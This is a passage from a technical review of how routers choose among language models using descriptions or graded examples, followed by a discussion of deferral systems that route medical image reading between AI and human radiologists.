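On F1, a score that gives credit for partly correct answers, Router-R1 rose from 0.538 to 0.549 and GraphRouter from 0.448 to 0.450.

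Each of the four sets had 500 questions, so Router-R1 gained 11 exact answers out of 2,000. It improved on two sets and got worse on the other two. The router samples its words at random, so a second run with the original six models would also change some answers. If 200 questions switched between right and wrong, chance alone would typically produce a net change of about 14. The test therefore doesn't show that the extra descriptions helped, though they did no visible harm.

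The router may hardly have called the new models. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often it did, and they note that without a cost penalty, it converged towards always calling LLaMA-3.1-70B. A router that did this would score about the same regardless of which descriptions were added. The questions were also factual, so even a router that used the descriptions perfectly would have gained little from the creative writing model.

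The training set-up encourages this habit because the pool of six models stayed the same throughout. The router could learn which names led to correct answers without learning how a description's wording relates to ability. Swapping two models' descriptions would be one way to check whether the router's calls follow the text or the name. Zhang and colleagues didn't test swapped, false or missing descriptions.

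### Descriptions in a graph

*GraphRouter* (Feng, Shen and You, 2024) combines descriptions with records of past answers. It represents tasks, queries and models as nodes in a graph. Each model's node starts as an embedding of its description and price. An edge connects the model to each query it has answered and stores the quality and cost of that answer. A graph neural network then updates each node using the average of its neighbours, so a model's node reflects its record as well as its description. The router picks the model whose node best matches the query and its task.

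A new model with no answers has no edges to queries, so the router must judge it from text alone. Feng and colleagues didn't test this case, because they gave the router each new model's results on 80 queries. They trained the router on six models, then added four more without retraining. It scored 0.207 on a measure that weighs quality and cost equally, compared with 0.219 for a trained version. Three of the four new models were Llama models, and the training pool already contained three other Llama models.

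In *RouteProfile*, Xu, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested a new model without using any of its answers. They trained two routers on seven models, froze the routers, and added Mistral-Small-24B using only public information, such as its family, description and published benchmark scores. When they wrote this information as plain text, neither router got any correct answers from the new model. They then built the model's profile from a graph that links each model to its family and benchmarks. With the best version of this profile, the new model correctly answered 41% of all queries with GraphRouter and 27% with a simpler router. Average quality rose from 0.532 to 0.613 with GraphRouter and 0.624 with the simpler router.

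But a router could do well without using the new model heavily. With another version of the profile, the simpler router reached 0.612 while getting correct answers from the new model on only 2% of queries. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

### What a description can convey

A model's description can supply facts that test prompts would not reveal, such as its price, the languages it supports or the longest document it accepts. A router can use these facts immediately, for instance by never sending a 100,000-token contract to a model that accepts at most 64,000 tokens.

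A description can also say which family a model belongs to. In a test where the router had no answers from any model, Xu and colleagues found that adding the model family to the benchmark scores raised average quality in all three designs, by 1.7 to 5.1 percentage points. Adding the benchmarks' subject areas as well helped in two designs and hurt in the third.

Skill is harder to convey in words. The descriptions in Router-R1's prompt call both Mixtral-8x22B and Gemma-2-27B "cutting-edge", and LLaMA-3.1-70B "state-of-the-art". Developers write model cards partly to promote their models, and GPT-4o's summaries kept the promotional tone. If every card makes such claims, they don't help a router choose. If one developer exaggerates more than the rest, a router that relies on the text will send that model too much work until someone edits the description. A company could limit this by writing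 the descriptions itself and including only facts it can check.

*ICL-Router* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a baseline that gives a language model written descriptions of how eight candidate models perform and asks it to choose one. Averaged over five benchmarks, the chosen models answered correctly 62.4% of the time, which was slightly better than choosing at random (57.9%) but worse than always using the best single model (69.1%).

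In an ablation, *TSRouter* (2026), a graph router for questions about time series, used bare names instead of descriptions, and its overall score fell only from 51.2 to 50.5. This router relies mostly on the connections in its graph, so the result doesn't show how much a description would help with a model that has no record.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *RLCascadeRouter*, using a router that reads model descriptions and can call up to three models in turn. They replaced the three models it used most with three unseen ones. The router chose the new models for 98% of queries, but its average score fell from 59.3% to 54.0%. Retraining on the new pool raised it to 60.6%. The plain mean of the nine benchmark scores in the same table fell more, from 68.1% to 58.9%, and rose to 68.5% after retraining. The reported averages therefore probably give more weight to larger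 benchmarks.

The router therefore used the new models but chose poorly among them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, it scored 11.4% before retraining and 19.8% after. It may also have relied on more than the descriptions, since its input includes each model's past results by type of query, computed from the training data.

### Reading examples instead

ICL-Router uses a model's results rather than a description of the model. Its input lists which of 500 hard prompts the model got right, so adding a new model only requires running it on the same prompts. ICL-Router scored 76.3% in the comparison above. In *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere*, Lai and Ye (2026) extend the idea with RouteFM, which they trained on many different pools of models so that it can work with far fewer examples.

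For each candidate, RouteFM receives a list of observations. An observation consists of the embedding of a past prompt (4,096 numbers), the quality of the model's answer from 0 to 1, and its relative cost from 0 to 1. The router never receives a model's name, developer or size. It processes the observations in four steps:

1. A small network turns each observation into 256 numbers. It multiplies the prompt's features by those for quality and cost, so a wrong answer to a geometry problem has a different effect from a wrong answer to a history question.
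2. A set of 24 vectors, which Lai and Ye call capability tokens, starts out the same for every candidate. The tokens gather information from the observations through attention and become a profile of fixed size, however long the record is.
3. For a live prompt, the network retrieves the relevant parts of this profile. It also attends directly to the individual observations, much as cross-attention does with a human expert's context set, and combines the two results.
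4. Another network compares all the candidates with each other, then predicts each one's quality and relative cost on this prompt.

The router picks the candidate with the highest value of predicted quality minus λ times predicted cost. A company can add a new model by including observations of that model in the input, without changing any weights. In the image test described below, with eight observations per model, removing the comparison in the fourth step lowered quality by 1.3 points, and removing direct attention to the observations lowered it by 0.6.

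### Training on many pools

Lai and Ye trained RouteFM on four public collections containing 1.73 million graded answers. In each training episode, the router receives 8 to 1,024 observations of each of 6 to 24 models, presented in random order, and makes predictions for 16 to 32 other prompts. The pool changes between episodes and the models have no names, so the router can't learn to favour a particular name, as Router-R1 could.

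The loss has three parts. The first penalises errors in predicted quality and cost, and the second penalises ranking two candidates in the wrong order. The third is the regret, which measures the quality lost by choosing the wrong model:

max over m of y_m − Σ over m of π_m · y_m.

Here y_m is the actual quality of model m's answer. The weights π_m are a softmax over the predicted qualities, each first divided by 0.1, so a small lead in predicted quality produces a much larger weight.

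Suppose one model answers a prompt correctly and another gets it wrong. If the router predicts 0.6 for the first and 0.5 for the second, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the regret is 0.27. With the predictions reversed, the regret is 0.73. Predictions of 0.3 and 0.2 would also give a regret of 0.27, because only the difference between them matters. Training on the regret therefore teaches the router to choose well even when all its estimates are too high or all are too low.

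### How few examples are enough?

The main test of transfer used MMR-Bench, a collection of 10,370 questions about images, which Lai and Ye kept out of training. It covers seven datasets and nine models. The table gives the average quality of the chosen answers, out of 100. The last column shows the result of always using the model with the highest average in the observations, regardless of the prompt.

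| Observations per model | RouteFM | Best other method | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 73.2 | 71.0 | 70.7 |
| 16 | 74.6 | 73.4 | 73.1 |
| 32 | 74.9 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| 64 | 75.0 | 74.4 | 74.4 |
| 40% of each dataset | 76.1 | 76.1 | 75.8 |

Cutting the records from 64 observations to eight lowered RouteFM's score by 1.8 points and the simple rule's by 3.7. With the longer records, RouteFM led by only 0.4 points, so choosing a different model for each prompt added little on these datasets. Its larger lead with short records is probably because it better guesses which model is strongest overall.

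The comparison also has fewer distinct rivals than it lists. In *Task-Aware LLM Routing*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) designed one of them, TRouter, for subject areas without training data. TRouter and another rival, InferenceDynamics, have exactly the same scores as the simple rule at every record length. Their adapted versions probably made the same choices as the rule, so their scores don't show how the original methods would do.

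On text tasks included in its training, RouteFM beat the best other method by 0.8 points with eight observations and by 0.1 with 64. For the image questions, its embeddings represented both the picture and the text. With eight observations, a separately trained version that used only the text scored just 0.15 points lower, so the transfer to image questions hardly depended on the pictures. With 40% of each dataset as observations, the text-only version scored 1.2 points lower.

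The router didn't need further training on the new datasets. In a separate comparison with eight observations per model, the frozen router scored 75.2 and a version fine-tuned on labelled examples from MMR-Bench scored 75.1. The same network trained only on those examples scored 74.2.

To test how the router handles a new model, Lai and Ye treated each of the nine models in turn as the new one and gave the router 64 observations of each of the other eight. With eight observations of the new model, RouteFM did better than all the other methods, even though those that needed training had been refitted. With 16, it also did better than it had with only the original eight models. Eight were apparently too few for the average new model to improve the pool. Lai and Ye also tried zero and one, but they treat those results as stress tests and don't claim that the router can judge a model from so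 little.

### Descriptions or examples?

Describing a new model takes almost no work. Collecting examples takes more work than the small numbers suggest. RouteFM's observations came from the same dataset as the questions it had to route, so a company with seven kinds of work would need 16 graded answers for each, or 112 in total. Most of the effort goes into preparing the correct answers, which the company can reuse for the next release. Descriptions are therefore most useful when nobody has correct answers to grade against, or for facts such as price and document length.

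Both approaches depend on the variety of the training pool. Router-R1 trained with only six descriptions, which is very few for learning how wording relates to skill. RouteFM trained on many more models, but its results still depended on the mix. When Lai and Ye left out one of the four collections, LLMRouterBench, and kept the amount of training the same, quality on the image questions with eight observations fell from 73.2 to 69.1, below the simple rule's 70.7. A company can easily compare a pretrained router with the simple rule on its own prompts before relying on the router.

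It can be hard to tell from either a description or examples that a new model is stronger than every training model. The descriptions already call older models "state-of-the-art", so the same words can't show that a new one is better. With examples, the router may interpret an excellent record in light of the weaker models it was trained on. Suppose the training models were right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, in equal numbers, and a new model that is right 98% of the time answers all eight examples correctly. Bayes' rule then puts its accuracy at 86%, so the router would still choose an existing model known to be right 90% of the time. More examples would bring the estimate closer to 90% but never above it. Simple counting doesn't have this limit, since 63 right answers out of 64 give an estimate of 97% under a uniform prior.

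RouteFM is probably less rigid than this, because its training tasks are likely to include easy ones on which some models were nearly perfect. Its published results average over all nine newcomers, so they don't show how it handled the strongest. The test by Huang and colleagues didn't cover this case either, because no replacement had a higher average score than the best model in the original pool. That model, GPT-5, averaged 65.1% on its own, and the best replacement, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 59.6%.

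A router's ability to make fine distinctions among many models may also matter less than it seems. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six commercial routers in 14 settings. None did better than choosing at random between two well-chosen models at the same average cost, and some were more than ten percentage points worse. For most of the budgets they examined, a pool of two models came close to the best accuracy that routing by difficulty could achieve. A company with such a pool mainly needs to decide whether a new release should replace one of the two. That depends mostly on the new model's overall accuracy and price, which the company can measure directly.

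## Do results with simulated experts hold for real people?

Doctors' answers are much scarcer than a language model's, so most experiments on unseen human experts have simulated the experts. Each simulated expert is a short program that gives the correct label for each case with a fixed probability.

### What a simulated expert assumes

Mozannar and Sontag used an early version of this design. Tailor and colleagues added the overlap probability, and later papers use variations of the design. Each of the usual assumptions makes some methods look better than they would in a clinic.

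| Assumption about the expert | What it favours |
|---|---|
| She never makes a mistake in her speciality | Methods that identify a speciality from a few answers, such as set encoders |
| She has the same chance of being right on every other class | Methods that describe her by her best class |
| Her mistakes don't depend on how hard the case is | Counting answers per class, and deferral in general |
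| She doesn't change | Context sets gathered once |

The assumption about difficulty probably matters most, because a system mostly defers the cases that its classifier finds hard. Suppose four in five cases are easy, and the classifier gets 97% of the easy ones and 62% of the hard ones right, or 90% overall. A simulated expert who is right on 85% of easy and hard cases alike would raise system accuracy to 94.6% by taking the hard ones. A real doctor with the same average might be right on 90% of the easy cases and 65% of the hard ones, and would raise system accuracy only to 90.6%.

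Simulation can also put a method at a disadvantage. Simulated experts usually pick their wrong answers at random, while real doctors tend to confuse particular diagnoses. Segregativity, the conformal method's measure of how well an expert separates the plausible labels, is less informative when mistakes are random.

### Real people and distorted photographs

The human-labelled dataset in *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* is ImageNet-16H, which contains 1,200 photographs in 16 everyday classes, such as dogs, boats and chairs. Each photograph appears at four levels of phase noise, which misaligns the wave patterns that make up an image and makes shapes hard to recognise. The 145 annotators were recruited online and labelled about 200 images each.

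Real people's mistakes depend on the image, and strong noise makes an image hard for everyone. A method that does well here can therefore work with experts who break the assumption about difficulty.

The test is weaker evidence about clinicians. Everyone knows what a dog looks like, so the annotators probably differ more in attention and eyesight than in specialist knowledge. They also see only the image given to the classifier, whereas a dermatologist can feel the lesion. Each annotator's 200 answers cover 16 classes, which leaves 12 or 13 per class. If half of them go into the context set, an estimated accuracy of 80% on one class has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. A method could do well by estimating how careful each person is overall, while learning little about which classes they are best at.

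### A rule tested on clinical records

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) used decisions that clinicians had made in real screening programmes. Its system, CoDoC, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC's deferral rule takes only the confidence score that a diagnostic AI gives an image. The rule has no information about who will read the image, so it is a form of average-expert rule.

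Dvijotham and colleagues left the manufacturer's diagnostic AI unchanged and fitted a rule for when to defer to clinicians. They used past cases with known outcomes, each with the AI's score and the clinicians' decision, to estimate how well clinicians do at each score. Because cancers are rare, they smoothed these estimates across nearby scores. The rule defers wherever clinicians are expected to do better than the AI. A setting controls how much sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) counts relative to specificity (the share of cancer-free cases correctly identified).

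Suppose the AI would clear all 1,000 women in a narrow band of scores, ten of whom have cancer. Clinicians would catch six of the ten but also recall 50 healthy women. In a population like the UK test set, which had 414 cancers among 25,856 women, deferring this band to clinicians would raise sensitivity by 1.4 percentage points and lower specificity by 0.2. The rule should defer unless specificity counts for more than about seven times as much as sensitivity.

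The table gives sensitivity and then specificity, in per cent, for some of the tests. The tuberculosis figures come from screening centres in Bangladesh, where the task was to decide from a chest X-ray who needed a laboratory test.

| Test | Clinicians | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, one reader, set for sensitivity | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 72.6 / 91.8 |
| UK mammograms, one reader, set for specificity | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 64.4 / 96.5 |
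| UK mammograms, double reading | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
| US mammograms, another developer's AI | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 |
| Tuberculosis, manufacturer 3 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.7 / 62.7 | 89.2 / 67.7 |
| Tuberculosis, manufacturer 5 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 92.8 / 69.1 | 91.8 / 71.7 |

The double-reading result is the most impressive. In the UK, two people read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. When CoDoC deferred to this process, it did slightly better than the process alone on both measures, and human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. By these figures, false positives fell by about a fifth, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 25%.

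Other comparisons need more care. Dvijotham and colleagues allowed a margin of five percentage points when judging a measure no worse, and five points of sensitivity is about 20 of the 414 cancers. They describe CoDoC with a single reader as more accurate than double reading, but at the setting for specificity its sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, meaning it missed about 13 more cancers. The US result in the table is based on about 30 cancers, of which CoDoC and the clinicians each caught 29.

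For tuberculosis, CoDoC significantly improved three of the five commercial AI systems, raising specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points with almost no loss of sensitivity. The other two systems were already much better than the radiologists. To test whether any rule based on the score alone could have improved these two, Dvijotham and colleagues fitted a very flexible rule directly to the test cases, but it gained almost nothing. A rule that also used the image might still find cases where radiologists do better.

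### Clinicians the rule had not seen

Dvijotham and colleagues also evaluated CoDoC separately for each UK reader whose decisions were not in the training data. Sensitivity, specificity or both improved for every reader. Compared with the reader working alone, the mean gains were 5.4 points in sensitivity and 0.9 points in specificity.

This is good evidence that an average-expert rule can be useful to real newcomers. Describing each reader might still help, but Dvijotham and colleagues did not compare CoDoC with a rule that adapts to each reader. Part of the gain would also come from the AI's own reading, regardless of the clinician. All the readers worked in one national screening programme, so they may have been more alike than doctors elsewhere.

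The clinicians had made their decisions before CoDoC existed. If CoDoC were deployed, a radiologist would mainly receive cases where the AI's prediction was uncertain, and might read them differently. Google DeepMind (2023) called the setting "hypothetical", and Dvijotham and colleagues say prospective studies are needed.

### Would warm-up cases describe a new radiologist?

In the warm-up that Tailor and colleagues suggest for a new radiologist, the hospital has to deliberately include old cases with cancer. In breast screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, so 50 old mammograms chosen at random would usually include no cancers. A typical Australian test set has 60 cases, about 20 of them with cancer, according to *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* (Qenam, Li and colleagues, 2024). With 20 cancers, a measured sensitivity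 of 80% has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

A radiologist may also read images differently when she knows it is a test. In *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic. On average, they did better in the clinic than in the laboratory, and they differed less from one another in the clinic.

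If warm-ups have the same effect, they could make a deferral rule adapt too much. Suppose two radiologists are right on 78% and 74% of difficult cases in the clinic, but on 75% and 62% in a warm-up. If the classifier is right on 68%, the system should defer to both radiologists, but based on the warm-up it would defer only to the better one.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found a smaller difference in the opposite direction. Ten readers each reread 200 of their own past cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between their original reports and their test readings was 0.72 in their usual workplace and 0.73 in a laboratory. A separate group who read one set twice under identical conditions reached only 0.77, so much of the disagreement was ordinary inconsistency. Agreement fell to 0.69 when readers did not have the women's earlier mammograms. A warm-up should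 therefore include all the information the doctor would normally have.

Sensitivity tended to be higher in the tests than in the clinic. Soh and colleagues suggest that Gur's radiologists did better in the clinic because they had computer-aided detection there. But Soh and colleagues' choice of cases may explain part of their own result. A full set contained ten cancers that the reader had caught and ten that she had missed, so her clinical sensitivity was 50% by design. On a second reading, she would probably catch some of the ones she had missed. Using old cases that the newcomer has never read would avoid this problem.

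The agreement was also weaker for some individuals than for the group, which matters because deferral requires assessing individuals. A larger study was more encouraging. Chen, James and colleagues (2020), in *Relationship Between Mammography Readers Real-life Performance and Performance in a Test set*, compared the test scores of 452 readers in England with their clinical records and found that readers with better test scores tended to have better clinical results. Readers with unusually poor scores detected 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for the others.

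A test can therefore identify readers who are weaker on average, but the clinical difference is small. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would find about 36 cancers at the lower rate and 40 at the higher one. Chance alone typically changes this count by about six, so even a full year's clinical record may not show which group she belongs to.

### Can background replace demonstrations?

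Describing an expert by her years in practice and certificates would take none of her time, but the evidence that these predict skill is mixed. *Radiologists vary in how accurately they interpret diagnostic mammograms* summarises a study of 123 US radiologists in which an academic affiliation, more years of experience and a focus on breast imaging were associated with more accurate diagnosis. OBG Management's account of the same study, *Do radiologists vary widely in how they interpret diagnostic mammograms?* (2008), reports that the number of mammograms read in the past year did not affect performance.

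The radiologists' sensitivity ranged from 27% to 100%. Some of that variation is probably due to chance, since they contributed an average of only about 290 mammograms each. But any real differences among radiologists with similar careers can't be predicted from their backgrounds.

Smaller studies disagree about reading volume. *Radiography advanced practitioners' clinical background* (Clerkin, Brennan and colleagues, 2023) tested 22 UK practitioners and found that sensitivity was related to both volume and years in the role. In *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, radiologists with up to ten years of experience caught 72.2% of cancers, while trainees caught 53.3%. Those who read at most 20 cases a week had higher specificity than those who read 101 to 200.

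An expert's background is therefore more useful as a starting point than as a full description of her skill. If years in practice had a correlation of 0.4 with skill, knowing them would reduce the standard deviation of a newcomer's likely skill by only 8%. A hospital could use years in practice to set the prior in the newcomer's competence profile, then update it based on her answers.

Among 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, none of years of experience, a thoracic speciality or familiarity with AI tools predicted who improved with the AI. Radiologists who were more accurate without the AI tended to remain more accurate with it. A deferral rule needs to predict a doctor's accuracy under the conditions in which she receives the case, so if she will see the AI's prediction, her context set should come from readings made with it.

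### Experts who change after they arrive

An accurate description of an expert can become outdated within hours. In the study that Mou and colleagues cite, the specificity of 197 radiologists fell during the morning. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2.9 million screening readings in Norway and found that true and false positives both became less common further into a batch of images, so sensitivity fell but specificity rose. A standard correction for tiredness could therefore adjust a doctor's estimated specificity in the wrong direction.

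Doctors who are new to a task can also improve while doing it. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI (abMRI) interpretation training*, readers new to breast MRI improved during the reading task without being told which answers were right, while experienced readers did not improve. The early answers in a novice's context set may therefore underestimate how accurate she is by the time she finishes it.

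Longer-term change is harder to measure. Qenam and colleagues compared 41 readers' cancer detection rates in the two years before and the two years after their first test set. Detection rose for 28 readers and fell for 13. The readers who improved had started with lower rates than those who declined, a pattern that chance variation would also produce.

A context set gathered once can't reflect such changes. The online method by Montreuil and colleagues can adapt to them because it keeps learning from live cases. But it learns only whether the answer it used was right, so when it defers to one doctor, it gets no information about how another would have done. To keep learning, it sometimes chooses at random among all the diagnoses and available doctors.

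Random choices are a serious obstacle to using the method in a clinic. If the system chose at random among seven diagnoses and three doctors, seven in ten of its choices would be random diagnoses. If it did this on 5% of cases, 3.5% of patients would get a random diagnosis. A clinic would have to let the system choose at random only among the doctors, which changes the method.

Montreuil and colleagues bound the regret, which is the extra loss compared with the best fixed rule in hindsight. Under their assumptions, expected regret over T cases grows no faster than

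(B · N^(3/2) · ρ + 1) · T^(2/3),

where N is the number of diagnoses plus the number of experts, and B and ρ limit the size of the weights and the inputs. The average regret per case therefore shrinks as cases accumulate, but more slowly with a larger pool. If the clinic goes from three doctors to 13, N doubles from 10 to 20 and the bound almost triples. Bringing the average back down would take about 23 times as many cases, or eight times as many under a more favourable condition. Real performance may be much better than the bound, but each doctor still has her own weights to learn. A set encoder uses the same weights for everyone.

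Low regret also doesn't guarantee that the system adapts when a doctor's accuracy changes. Suppose she is right on 90% of cases for six months, then falls ill and is right on 40% for the next six. The classifier is right on 70% throughout. The best rule that never changes uses the classifier all year and gets 70% right. Switching from the doctor to the classifier when she falls ill would get 80%. The method could learn to switch if its input included the date or another sign of the change.

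A simpler remedy is to build the competence profile from only the most recent answers. Suppose a doctor's accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, and the classifier's is 62%. With a window of 50 answers, her estimated accuracy takes about 30 new answers to fall to the classifier's level. With a window of 20, it takes about 12, but the estimate is noisier, so the system will sometimes stop deferring to a doctor whose accuracy hasn't changed.

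Both approaches need prompt feedback on whether the radiologist was right, which is often impossible to get in screening. If she recalls a healthy woman, further tests usually reveal the mistake quickly, but a cancer she misses may take years to appear. Dvijotham and colleagues used 39 months of follow-up to establish which women in the UK data had cancer. A system that learned from quick feedback would detect extra false alarms long before it detected missed cancers.

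It would also stop getting answers from a doctor once it stopped deferring to her, so it could not detect when she had recovered. Old cases avoid both problems because their outcomes are already known. A hospital could add a few to each doctor's normal work, without marking them as tests, and replace them regularly so that she doesn't recognise them.
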